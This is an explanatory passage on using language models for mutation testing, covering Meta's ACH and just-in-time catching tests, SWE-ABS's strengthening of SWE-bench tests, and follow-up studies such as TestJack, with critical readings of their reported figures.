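In the programming exercises, a large set of reference tests could confirm that a surviving mutant was faulty. A software company usually has no such tests for its own code, so a surviving mutant is useful only if it leads to a new test. Meta uses a language model to write both the mutant and the test. Its tool ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) takes a description of a possible problem, inserts faults of that kind into the code and writes tests that catch them. A newer system at Meta uses mutants to look for bugs in newly submitted code changes.

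*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) presents ACH as the first large industrial deployment of model-written mutants. Earlier mutation testing systems at Google and Facebook did not use language models, and engineers had to write the tests that kill the mutants.

### From a written concern to a new test

The description can come from a past bug, a user requirement, a regulation or an engineer's worry. In the 2024 deployment, it came from past privacy faults. ACH worked on Android code written in Kotlin, one class (a unit of code that groups related data and methods) at a time. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote both the mutants and the tests and did all the judging, so a kind of fault that it overlooks could be missing from both.

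ACH processes each class in five steps:

1. The model receives the class, its existing tests, some context about the concern and the code change from a past fault. It rewrites the class so that each method contains a typical bug that would cause a similar privacy violation.
2. ACH builds the altered class and runs the existing tests on it. It keeps the mutant only if it builds and every test passes. Once it has one such mutant, it generates no more for that class.
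3. ACH discards the mutant if its text is identical to the original. Otherwise, a second prompt shows the model both versions and asks whether they always do exactly the same thing.
4. If the model judges that they differ, a third prompt asks it to extend the existing tests with new ones that pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
5. ACH runs each new test on both versions. It sends the test to an engineer only if the test consistently passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

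A mutant in ACH is a whole class that may contain several faults. One obvious fault is enough for the existing tests to kill the mutant, even if the others are subtle. A new test also needs to expose only one of the faults.

The prompt in step 1 includes the existing tests but does not ask the model to write faults that they would miss, so these are not test-aware mutants in the sense of the Calgary experiment. Instead, ACH runs the tests and removes the faults that they already catch.

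Suppose a program that uses the leap-year function to date historical records once gave wrong results for years before 1582. Given a description of that bug as the concern, a model might plant the calendar mutant. The mutant survives the suite's four tests, so ACH would keep it, and the model could then kill it by adding a test for 1500. A tool that writes tests for unexecuted lines would not add that test, because coverage is already complete.

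### Properties that ACH can check

Foster and colleagues distinguish between properties that ACH guarantees and properties that they only hope its tests will have.

| Property of a new test | How ACH or an engineer establishes it |
|---|---|
| It builds | ACH compiles it |
| It passes reliably on the current code | ACH runs it repeatedly |
| It catches a fault that the existing tests miss | ACH runs the existing tests and the new test on the mutant |
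| It executes new lines | ACH measures coverage and reports any increase, but does not require one |
| It is relevant to the concern | The prompts encourage this, and an engineer judges the result |
| It matches the style of the existing tests | The prompts include those tests, and an engineer judges the result |

A test that fails on the mutant proves that the mutant behaves differently from the original code, but not that the difference is a privacy violation or that the original is correct. If the current code already leaks private data, ACH could write a test that passes only if the leak continues. This is one reason engineers still review every test.

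### Results from late 2024

Foster and colleagues report on ACH's use between 28 October and 31 December 2024 across seven Meta platforms and some code that several of them share.

| Stage | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 10,795 | |
| Mutants generated | 31,677 | About three per class |
| Built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 | 29% |
| Judged non-equivalent | 4,660 | 51% |
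| Tests that killed a mutant | 571 | 12% |

ACH stops after one surviving mutant per class, so the 9,095 survivors came from 84% of the classes. Not every survivor revealed a gap in the tests, since 2,246 were identical to the original code. The model judged another 1,016 to be equivalent to the original and gave no answer for 1,173. ACH pursued only the remaining 4,660.

The model produced a test for 571 of the 4,660 mutants it had judged non-equivalent. Some of the other 4,089 were probably equivalent mutants that it had misjudged, and for others it presumably failed to write a working test. Foster and colleagues estimate that about 3,900 mutants were truly non-equivalent, which would raise the success rate from 12% to 15%. The success rate among mutants judged non-equivalent ranged from 3% for Meta's wearable devices to 25% for WhatsApp.

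The 571 mutants are the only ones that ACH proved to differ from the original. They meet the standard of surviving the existing tests and changing the program's behaviour, although that change may not be a fault that matters to anyone.

### Comparison with tests written for coverage

Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) did not execute any new lines. A tool that kept only tests that added line coverage would have discarded them, even though each caught a change that the existing tests missed. When Meta (2025) announced ACH, it likewise said that the tool targets specific faults rather than uncovered code.

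Meta already had a tool, TestGen-LLM, which asks a model for tests that execute lines the existing tests miss. It had written tests for 32% of the classes, compared with 5.3% for ACH. But its tests killed only 2% of the mutants judged non-equivalent, while ACH's killed 12%.

Part of the gap arose because TestGen-LLM had no tests in many of the classes. About 70% of the mutants it missed were in those classes. In the classes where it had tests, they killed roughly 6% of the mutants, a figure calculated from the published percentages.

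The comparison also favours ACH by design. ACH gave its model each mutant before the model wrote a test, and kept the test only if it killed that mutant. TestGen-LLM's model was given none of the mutants. The result is good evidence that tests written for coverage miss many of these faults, but it does not show that a language model has to write the faults.

Foster and colleagues did not try operator mutants in ACH. They say that model-written mutants are more likely to be relevant to a particular concern, which is plausible, but they did not measure the difference. Operator mutants might have led to some of the same tests. For example, if a method checks whether a user may read a message, an operator that replaces the check with `true` creates a privacy fault, even though the operator is not specific to privacy. A test that kills this mutant could also kill a model-written mutant with a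 more elaborate faulty check.

Other privacy faults are harder to produce with a fixed rule. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) gives the example of a message that reaches an unintended audience. If a program has two valid recipient lists and chooses the wrong one, the fault may depend on what the lists mean. To find out how often this matters, Meta could plant operator mutants in the same classes, have the same model write tests for the survivors, and run each set of tests on the mutants the other set was written for.

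### How engineers judged the tests

In an initial trial, ACH submitted 30 tests through Meta's normal code review process. Engineers accepted 23 as they were and another four after simple changes. They rejected two and left one unreviewed.

In December 2024, Meta organised review sessions for engineers who work on WhatsApp and Messenger. They reviewed 191 tests and accepted 140 (73%). They also scored 175 tests for relevance to privacy:

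| Relevance to privacy | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely related | 15 | 9% |
| Possibly related | 48 | 27% |
| Don't know | 13 | 7% |
| Possibly unrelated | 35 | 20% |
| Definitely unrelated | 64 | 37% |

The reported 36% relevance rate combines the top two rows, and most of those tests were only possibly related. The 73% acceptance rate applies only to the 191 tests in these sessions, though Meta later described it as the rate for "the generated tests".

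Messenger engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests. WhatsApp engineers accepted 50 of 91, although they rated a slightly higher share as relevant than the Messenger engineers did. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams may have had different standards for what belongs in their code.

Before the first Messenger session, the researchers removed ten tests that only concerned null pointer exceptions, a common crash that occurs when a program uses a missing value. They expected engineers to reject these tests as irrelevant to privacy. But the engineers readily accepted tests unrelated to privacy if they found them useful for something else, so the researchers stopped removing them.

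The engineers' comments show mixed opinions of tests that, like these 277, added no coverage. Engineers tended to accept tests that executed new and non-trivial code, or that checked an awkward special case even without new coverage. They tended to reject tests that added no coverage or covered only trivial code. Killing a new mutant was therefore not always enough to persuade a reviewer. The study does not report separate acceptance rates for tests with and without new coverage.

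The overall acceptance rate was also very similar to the rates in Meta's earlier sessions for tests written only to increase coverage. This rate shows that engineers found most of ACH's tests worth having, but not that they preferred them to the older tool's tests.

In September 2025, Meta said it was extending ACH beyond privacy and Kotlin to other concerns and languages. The results it reported were still from the 2024 trial.

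### Why equivalent mutants do not reach reviewers

Google's system shows surviving mutants to developers, so an equivalent mutant can waste their time. In ACH, engineers review tests and see a mutant only as an example of what a test catches. Such a mutant can't be equivalent, because the test passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

ACH still wastes computation on an equivalent mutant, because the model may try to write a test that cannot exist. The detector in step 3 is meant to remove these mutants, but it can miss some. It can also discard a real fault, and Meta then loses any test that the fault would have led to.

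Precision and recall measure the detector's mistakes. Precision is the share of mutants the detector calls equivalent that are equivalent, and recall is the share of all equivalent mutants that it identifies. High precision is more important for ACH because it means the detector discards fewer useful mutants by mistake.

Foster and colleagues examined 381 surviving mutants whose text differed from the original and judged 137 of them (36%) to be equivalent. If cases where the model gave no answer are counted as "equivalent", the detector correctly identified 65 of the 137, missed 72 and wrongly labelled 17 others equivalent, for a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47.

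Many of the misses occurred because the detector treated a bug described in a comment as real. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model had only added a comment, which has no effect on how a program runs. One such comment described a bug in which the program fails to check whether a user is inactive, but the code below it had not changed.

Removing the added comments reduced the number of misses from 72 to 8. The researchers also counted the mutants that were identical to the original from the start, which a plain text comparison can find without a language model. With both changes, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96.

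These figures measure how the whole filter performed on mutants that were mostly easy to judge. As Foster and colleagues point out, they do not show that the model is good at deciding whether two different pieces of code are equivalent. The model that inserted the faults usually either changed the code's behaviour obviously or did not change it at all. Only ten of the 381 cases required the human assessor to think noticeably longer.

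The assessors also departed from the usual definition of equivalence by counting a mutant as non-equivalent if it changed the program's internal state, even if the change never affected the output. A test that checks only the output could not kill such a mutant, which may explain a few of the cases where ACH failed to write a test.

### Detecting equivalent operator mutants

In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on mutants with fewer easy clues. They used 3,302 pairs of original and mutated methods in Java and 1,088 in C from MutantBench, a public collection of operator mutants. They removed all comments, then used half the pairs for training and half for testing.

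The researchers prompted some models with the two methods, with or without three worked examples, and told them to answer only "yes" or "no". Other models turned the code into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent it, and a small classifier made the judgment from these. The researchers either trained only the classifier or fine-tuned the language model along with it.

They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. They calculated F1 separately for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants and averaged the two, so a detector could not score well by ignoring the rarer group. The table gives each method's best result and the score for always giving the more common answer, calculated from the numbers of mutants in the test set.

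| Method | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common answer | 46% | 45% |
| Comparing compiled code | 51% | 10% |
| Prompt without examples | 61% | 30% |
| Prompt with three examples | 56% | 60% |
| Embeddings, only the classifier trained | 82% | 75% |
| Embeddings, language model fine-tuned as well | 87% | 92% |

In C, prompts without examples did worse than giving the same answer every time. Fine-tuning made the largest difference, even for small models. UniXCoder, which has only 110 million parameters, had the best Java result and took about 0.04 seconds per pair, so a company could check thousands of mutants in a few minutes.

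Comparing compiled code scored low partly because Shu and colleagues counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer. If two methods compile to the same machine code, they are equivalent, so the comparison rarely produces a false claim of equivalence when both compile.

The high scores for fine-tuning also call for some caution. The mutants came from only 19 Java programs and 18 C programs, and the researchers split them at random, so mutants of the same program could appear in both training and testing. A model could learn what matters in a particular program without learning to judge an unfamiliar one. About 83% of the C mutants are also equivalent, far above the estimates of 4% to 39% that the researchers cite for real software.

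The prompted models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the prompt did not let them reason before answering. Current models may do much better. Still, ACH's detector also used a plain prompt without examples, so these results are another reason not to expect its recall of 0.96 to hold on subtler mutants.

### Hardening tests and catching tests

ACH's tests must pass on the current code, so they can only protect it against later changes. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call such tests hardening tests and distinguish them from catching tests, which fail on the current version and may reveal a bug in it. Each type has a weak and a strong form:

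| Type of test | Result on the current version | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hardening | Passes | It would correctly fail on at least one possible next version |
| Strong hardening | Passes, and should pass | The same |
| Weak catching | Fails | None |
| Strong catching | Fails, and should fail | None |

An oracle is a source of correct answers about what a program should do. Hardening tools avoid having to find one by treating the current program as correct. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta call this the "Regression Only Trap" because such tools can detect only regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

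They illustrate the danger with a database in which each new product should start with an empty list of suppliers. A test checks this with the Python expression `not locs`, where `locs` is the list. The expression is true for an empty list, but also for `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. If the program already has a bug that sets the list to `None`, the test passes and the faulty program looks correct. A stronger test would check that `locs` is not `None` and that its length is zero.

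An engineer's review can turn a weak hardening test into a strong one. ACH has already shown that the test catches a particular fault, so the engineer only has to confirm that the code's current behaviour is correct. With TestGen-LLM, the engineer also has to judge whether the test is likely to catch a fault.

The oracle is harder to avoid for a catching test. Suppose a developer changes the leap-year function so that it applies the simpler rule before 1582. A test that expects 1500 to be an ordinary year passes on the old version and fails on the new one. The test has caught a bug if the developer introduced the cut-off by mistake, but the failure is a false alarm if the program is now meant to follow the calendar that people used at the time. Only the developer's intention distinguishes the two cases, because the code and the test are the same in both.

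### Looking for bugs before a change lands

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates catching tests for newly submitted changes. It runs overnight on spare computing capacity and selects the previous day's changes that a separate model rates as most likely to cause a serious failure. Meta (2026) says that such tests are becoming more useful as AI agents write more code, because the code changes faster than engineers can maintain a permanent test suite. The tests never enter the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them, and an engineer looks at one only if it appears to have found a bug.

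Tests generated overnight can still be ready in time for a code review. Harman and colleagues estimate that the first human response to a code change realistically takes about eight hours, which leaves time to generate and run many tests.

The system uses mutants in two ways. The simpler method, which the researchers call "dodgy diff" (a diff is Meta's term for a code change), treats the developer's change as a mutant of the previous version. The model writes tests that pass on the previous version and fail on the new one. These tests can show that behaviour has changed, but not whether the developer wanted the change.

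The intent-aware method is more elaborate:

1. A model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary.
2. It lists the risks, meaning mistakes that a programmer could make while pursuing that purpose.
3. It turns each risk into a mutant of the previous version.
4. It writes tests that pass on the previous version and fail on the mutants.
5. The system runs those tests on the developer's actual change and keeps the ones that fail.

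In ACH, the mutant represents a fault that someone might introduce later, whereas here it is a guess at a fault that the developer may already have introduced. The guess does not have to be exact, because a test written for the mutant may also fail on the real bug if the two are coupled.

Suppose a developer wants to simplify the formula in the leap-year function without changing its results. A model could list losing the 400 rule as a risk, plant that fault in the old version and write a test for the year 2000. If the new formula gets 2000 wrong for any reason, the test will fail.

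### How often the tests found a change in behaviour

Becker and colleagues compared the two methods with tests from Meta's hardening tools, which had access only to the version before the change. They also counted tests that failed by chance on a new version while ACH was generating hardening tests for it. In this study, a weak catch is a test that passes on the previous version and fails on the new one.

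| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by chance | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | Not reported |
| TestGen-LLM, no new coverage required | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| TestGen-LLM, new coverage required | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | Not reported |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

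The last column includes only changes for which the method produced at least one test. Overall, 3.8% of the tests from the two methods that used the change were weak catches. This is about four times the rate for ACH and for TestGen-LLM with its coverage requirement, and about 20 times the rate for tests found by chance.

The fourfold figure in InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) counts failing tests before anyone has decided whether the failure is a bug or an intended change, though the article presents it as an improvement in finding bugs. The comparison also leaves out the strongest baseline, TestGen-LLM without its coverage requirement, which produced weak catches at a rate of 2.0%. The new methods together produced them at only about twice that rate, and dodgy diff on its own was barely ahead.

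The intent-aware method clearly beat every baseline and needed only about 1.3 tests per change, compared with 3.8 for TestGen-LLM without the coverage requirement. But the experiment can't show how much the mutants contributed, because the model also had the developer's purpose and a list of risks, and it might have written equally good tests directly from that list. Becker and colleagues did not test this, nor did they try tests written for operator mutants of the previous version.

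### False alarms and confirmed bugs

Almost all of the weak catches were false alarms. Meta built two kinds of filter to reduce the number that people had to examine. One asks several language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, how likely the failure is to reveal an unexpected bug. The other applies fixed rules to the code, the test and the record of the test run.

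Some of the rules reject a failure if, for example, the test infrastructure broke down or the test required items in an order that the program does not guarantee. Others flag suspicious failures, such as a value that changes from true to false although the developer did not edit the expression that defines it, or any change in behaviour when the developer meant only to reorganise the code.

In a study of 600 weak catches, the language-model filter reduced the amount of human review by about 70%. When it dismissed a failure as a false alarm, it was right more than 98% of the time. Becker and colleagues point out that this percentage is uninformative, since a filter that dismissed every failure would also score very highly. They believe the filter discarded no real bugs, but this is harder to establish.

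They also compared the filters' results on changes that engineers had accepted with those on changes that had been abandoned, reverted or sent back. For dodgy diff, all three filter scores marked failures as likely bugs significantly more often in the second group, but none did for the intent-aware method.

In one sample, the intent-aware method produced a weak catch for 17% of the accepted changes and about 11% of the others. This suggests that a higher rate of weak catches need not mean a higher rate of bugs. However, the comparison doesn't measure accuracy directly, because developers abandon changes for many reasons and accepted changes can contain bugs.

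Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team selected 41 promising test failures and sent each developer a short message asking whether the new behaviour was intended. Developers confirmed that eight (19.5%) were bugs. After a detailed analysis, the team concluded that four of the eight would have caused serious failures in production. Developers responded to the other four by adding protective code in two cases and abandoning the change in the other two.

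Four out of five messages were therefore false alarms, even though people had chosen which failures to report. Harman and colleagues had earlier suggested a conservative target of at least 80% real alarms. Becker and colleagues argue that the lower rate is acceptable because a developer can answer the message in a few minutes without reading any test code. Developers also receive it soon after writing the change, while they still remember the details.

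Preventing four serious failures may well be worth 33 unnecessary questions, although the computing and the selection of the 41 failures also take resources. The researchers do not say how many of the eight bugs, if any, they found with the intent-aware method, which bases its mutants on inferred risks.

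## SWE-ABS: wrong patches written to pass SWE-bench's tests

Meta's engineers use mutants to improve the tests for their own code, while *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to improve the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades AI coding agents. A model wrote mutants, in this case wrong solutions that pass the benchmark's tests, and then wrote new tests that reject them. The strengthened test suites rejected about a fifth of the leading agents' solutions that had passed the original tests. But most of those rejections came from tests that the model wrote before it had made any mutants.

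### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and the project's code as it was before the developers resolved the issue. The agent then submits a patch, a set of changes to the code.

The developers' own change contains a solution, called the reference patch, and tests that fail without it and pass with it, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. The grader runs these tests on the agent's version, along with older tests for features that should still work, and accepts the agent's patch if they all pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for quality.

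The developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix. They had no reason to anticipate the wrong fixes that dozens of AI agents would later submit, so their tests may accept some of them.

In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named value that the other program can read. Python requires such values to be text, so the reference patch converts the password first:

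`subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`

Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text. These patches work as well as the reference patch if the password is already text, but if it is a number, such as 123456, Python raises an error. The original tests used only text passwords, so all 25 patches passed. SWE-ABS added a test with a numeric password, which they fail.

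A coverage tool would not have found this gap, because a test with a text password already executes the line. A mutation testing tool could have found it, even without a model-written mutant. A fixed rule that replaces a function call with its argument would turn `str(passwd)` into `passwd`, which is the mistake the agents made.

The seriousness of the mistake is also debatable. Yu and colleagues treat the conversion as part of the task, but a reviewer who expects every password to be text might accept a patch without it.

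### From new tests to wrong patches

SWE-ABS processes each task in six steps, with GPT-5 as the default model:

1. The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests. It writes more tests, especially for unusual cases, and adjusts them until the reference patch passes.
2. It reviews its tests for details that only the reference patch would match, such as the exact wording of an error message or the order of a list, and loosens them.
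3. A program finds the lines that affect the patched code or depend on it, within the same function or class. If the tests miss some of these lines, the model extends the tests to execute them.
4. The model writes up to two mutants, which are wrong versions of the reference patch. Each must concern the issue, behave incorrectly in some case and still pass the tests.
5. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
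6. For each relevant, non-equivalent mutant that passes the tests, the model has up to three attempts to write a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes.

These are test-aware mutants, like those in the Calgary experiment on short exercises. But here the model can run the tests and revise a mutant until it passes, so it does not have to predict the results. It must also explain why the mutant is wrong and why the tests will miss it.

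A task from Astropy, a library for astronomers, shows how a mutant can lead to a useful test. The library reads data files in which the word `NO` marks a missing value, and the task was to make it accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. The reference patch converts each value to upper case before comparing it with `NO`. The mutant accepts only `NO` and `no`. It passed the existing tests because they used only those two spellings, but it fails on `No` and `nO`.

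Simple operator mutants of that comparison would probably not have led to a test for `No`. Replacing `==` with `!=`, or removing the conversion to capitals, makes the program fail on `NO` or `no`, which the existing tests already check. A model is most useful for this kind of fault, though this is a single example.

### Equivalent mutants that fail a test

Most mutation testing tools, including Meta's, try to discard equivalent mutants. SWE-ABS also uses them to look for tests that are too strict. If the models classify a mutant as equivalent but it fails a test, the test-writing model loosens the tests until both the mutant and the reference patch pass.

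A strictly equivalent mutant cannot fail a test, so in practice this step applies to mutants that differ from the reference patch only in ways the issue allows.

For example, the leap-year function's specification starts at year 1, but its formula also treats year 0 as a leap year. Suppose a model copies that answer into a new test. A mutant that reports an error for year 0 would fail the test, but it meets the specification as well as the original does, so the test is at fault.

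The method depends on the models' judgement of equivalence. Their verdicts matched people's on 98 of 100 sampled mutants, though some of those cases may have been easy. In one task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the model's stated plan was to change how grid lines work, but its mutant only left out a comment. A mutant like that passes every test that the reference patch passes, so it cannot reveal an over-strict test.

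### Results on the leaderboard

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of the end of December 2025. The model had not used these patches when it wrote the tests, so they were a fair check of whether the tests catch mistakes that agents make.

The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The researchers call a task strengthened if at least one previously accepted patch now fails, and 251 of the 500 tasks met that definition.

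One rejected patch was for a task in Sphinx, a documentation tool that has to turn Python's internal representation of code back into text. The patch wrote the expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python. The original tests had no case with an empty pair of brackets.

The leading agent, TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 percentage points of each other, so small differences could reorder them. The order was much more stable among 29 models that used the same simple agent and originally scored from 8% to 74%, none of which moved more than three places.

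Yu and colleagues compared their tests with those from *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier tool that asks a model for additional tests but makes no mutants. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the 11,041 patches, in 10 tasks. SWE-ABS strengthened 25 times as many tasks. But UTBoost's own evaluation had identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. That evaluation probably used different patches, and the number of strengthened tasks depends on which wrong patches are tested. If UTBoost's figure were 26, SWE-ABS would still have strengthened about 10 times as many tasks.

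UTBoost also found errors in the program that reads the test results. Fixing them changed the recorded outcomes of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified without any new tests, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

Stronger tests cannot correct for tasks that a model has already seen. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in several programming languages. Yu and colleagues tried SWE-ABS on 150 of its tasks, with patches from 13 agents:

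| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 150 |
| Strengthened | 251 (50%) | 97 (65%) |
| Best original score | 78.8% | 45.9% |
| Average fall in score, in percentage points | 14.6 | 16.5 |

Scores fell by a similar amount on average on SWE-bench Pro, but the agents had fewer accepted patches there to begin with. If they scored about as well on the sample as on the whole benchmark, the new tests rejected more than a third of their accepted patches. Evidently, a benchmark with harder tasks does not necessarily have stronger tests. The rate also varied by language, from 49 of 65 Python tasks to two of 11 TypeScript tasks.

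### How much the mutants added

Yu and colleagues measured the tests from SWE-bench Verified at three stages. The last column of the table is calculated from the average fall in score across all 15,000 submissions (30 agents, each attempting 500 tasks).

| Tests | Strengthened tasks | Average fall in score, in percentage points | Accepted patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 190 | 10.34 | 1,551 |
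| With added coverage | 198 | 11.30 | 1,695 |
| With tests against mutants | 251 | 14.56 | 2,184 |

The initial tests account for 76% of the strengthened tasks and 71% of the rejected patches. A capable model that has the issue, the reference patch and the old tests can therefore find most of these gaps without mutants. Added coverage contributed little, which would make sense if most of the wrong patches fail on lines that the tests already execute.

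The mutants led to 53 more strengthened tasks and about 489 more rejected patches. The paper's text gives the increase as 44 tasks, but this does not match its table, and Yu and colleagues give 53 in their conference slides. The gain is substantial given that the mutants came last and could add only what the model had missed in two earlier rounds of writing tests. If they had come first, they would probably have led to many of the same tests as the initial round.

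However, some of the gain may have come from the mutant stage giving the model up to six more attempts at writing tests for a task. A comparison with the same number of attempts but no mutants would show how much the mutants contributed.

Yu and colleagues did not try operator mutants either. In the 53 tasks, the model-written mutants exposed weaknesses that remained after a model had written tests and improved their coverage, which is a demanding standard. But operator mutants of the reference patches might have exposed some of them too. The rule that removes a function call would have been enough to expose the weakness in the Django password example, though probably not the one in the Astropy `No` example.

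The method does not seem to depend on GPT-5. In a random sample of 50 tasks, SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 31 tasks with each of two models, GPT-5 and GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The GPT-5 tests lowered scores slightly more. With GPT-5, SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 per task.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Every new test must accept the reference patch, but it may still reject a different patch that solves the problem equally well. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found such over-strict tests in 53.

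One was for pytest, a testing tool, which crashed when it tried to display certain binary values. The reference patch displays them safely and happens to shorten them to 42 characters. The issue did not include a length limit, and the function used in the patch normally allows 240 characters. But the new tests required the output to fit within 42, so they would have rejected a correct patch that kept the normal limit.

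The researchers corrected or removed the over-strict tests before calculating their main results. They also reported that if SWE-ABS adds no tests to those 53 tasks, the number of strengthened tasks falls from 251 to 206, and the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683. Those 1,683 are still 15% of all accepted patches, so over-strict tests in the 53 tasks cannot explain most of the result.

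Even after the corrections, the 53 tasks averaged about nine rejected patches each, compared with fewer than four for the other tasks. The issues in those tasks may have been unusually vague, so that agents misunderstood them more often, or some of the corrected tests may still have been too strict.

By coincidence, the mutants also added 53 tasks. The two groups differ, because leaving out the mutants' 53 tasks would have reduced the total to 198, not 206. But up to 45 tasks could belong to both. If the overlap is that large, many of the tests that the mutants inspired would have needed correction by hand.

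Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches, but their aim was to sort them by type of error. They attributed nearly half to faulty logic and about a third to incomplete fixes, though the figures differ slightly between the paper and the slides.

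People can find it hard to tell whether a rejected patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier audit called PatchDiff, in which reviewers examined 77 accepted patches that behaved differently from the reference patch. The reviewers judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

More recent models also write over-strict tests. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran model-written tests on 82,579 patches from coding agents for 619 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches, more than any other model's, but accepted only 50% of the correct ones.

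These figures probably overstate the problem for SWE-ABS, which keeps only tests that accept the reference patch. GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference patch in only 59% of the tasks. Lu and colleagues also used the benchmarks' official tests to decide which patches were correct, so some of the patches they counted as correct may have been wrong.

The developers' original tests can also be too strict. One Astropy task asks for a clearer error message, and the original test requires the developers' exact wording. SWE-ABS loosened its own test for that task to look only for key words such as "expected" and "found". But SWE-ABS ran its tests only on patches that the original tests had accepted, so it can lower an agent's score but cannot restore credit for a correct patch that the original tests rejected.

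### Real wrong solutions in place of mutants

Thousands of people or AI agents may attempt the same task, and their wrong solutions can take the place of mutants. In the HumanEval comparison by Liu and colleagues, such solutions were a better guide to which tests to add than operator mutants. But someone has to attempt the task first, whereas a model can write mutants for a new task immediately.

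Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for wrong answers from 20,375 programs that the programming contest site AtCoder had accepted as correct. Coding agents wrote up to 50 test inputs for each of 106 problems, using only the problem statement and one accepted solution. To avoid relying on one reference solution, the researchers took the expected answer from agreement among eight accepted programs. A separate program checked that each input obeyed the problem's rules. OpenAI's Codex exposed 589 wrong programs, and five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4% of the total. The checks also excluded 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs that the rules did not allow.

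This way of confirming faults suits contests, where the rules are precise and the researchers could leave out problems with more than one right answer. A SWE-bench task usually has only one reference patch and a much less precise description.

In that study, the agents did not see the programs that their tests would judge. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model one wrong contest program at a time and asked for an input that would break it. They chose programs that a weaker test suite had accepted but the official tests had rejected. Their system first tested its own answer-checking program by trying wrong answers that it might accept and unusual but correct answers that it might reject. SWE-ABS uses non-equivalent and equivalent mutants for the same two purposes.

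*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to coding agents and compared it directly with SWE-ABS. A model reads an accepted patch and writes tests for requirements the patch may violate. The reference patch must pass each test. A second model then checks the test against the task description, without using the reference patch to decide what the task requires. This check is meant to prevent the over-strict tests that Yao and colleagues criticise in SWE-ABS.

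They tried several methods on 2,931 accepted patches from three newer benchmarks:

| Method | Patches rejected | Share of the full audit's rejections found | Share of its own rejections that the full audit confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestJack's full audit of every patch | 1,265 | | |
| SWE-ABS | 248 | 9.9% | 50.4% |
| TestJack's tests written without seeing any patch | 345 | 13.4% | 49.3% |
| TestJack's cheaper version, which audits a few patches per task | 1,863 | 72.4% | 49.2% |

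SWE-ABS found few of the faults, but so did TestJack when its model had not seen any patches. Most of TestJack's advantage therefore seems to come from reading real patches, which can fail in ways that a model does not predict. But the comparison favours TestJack, because its own full audit is the standard for judging whether a rejection is right. If SWE-ABS rejected a patch that the audit accepted, the patch could be correct, or it could have a fault that the audit missed.

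Yao and colleagues also ran the full audit on SWE-bench Verified, where it rejected 61 of 805 accepted patches (7.6%), compared with 19.8% for SWE-ABS. The two studies used patches from different agents, and those in the TestJack study all came from the newer GPT-5.6-sol, which may make fewer such mistakes. Some of SWE-ABS's tests could also still be too strict, or TestJack could miss faults that they catch. Running both methods on the same SWE-bench Verified patches, and having people review the cases where the results differ, would help to separate these explanations.

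## Two models in a loop: one writes faults, the other writes tests

SWE-ABS writes its wrong patches and the tests against them in a single pass. AdverTest, the system presented in *Test vs Mutant*, works in a loop. It uses a language model in two roles, one writing tests for a piece of code and the other planting faults in it, with each responding to the other's latest work. The loop changes only the prompts, whereas some training methods also update the models' weights.

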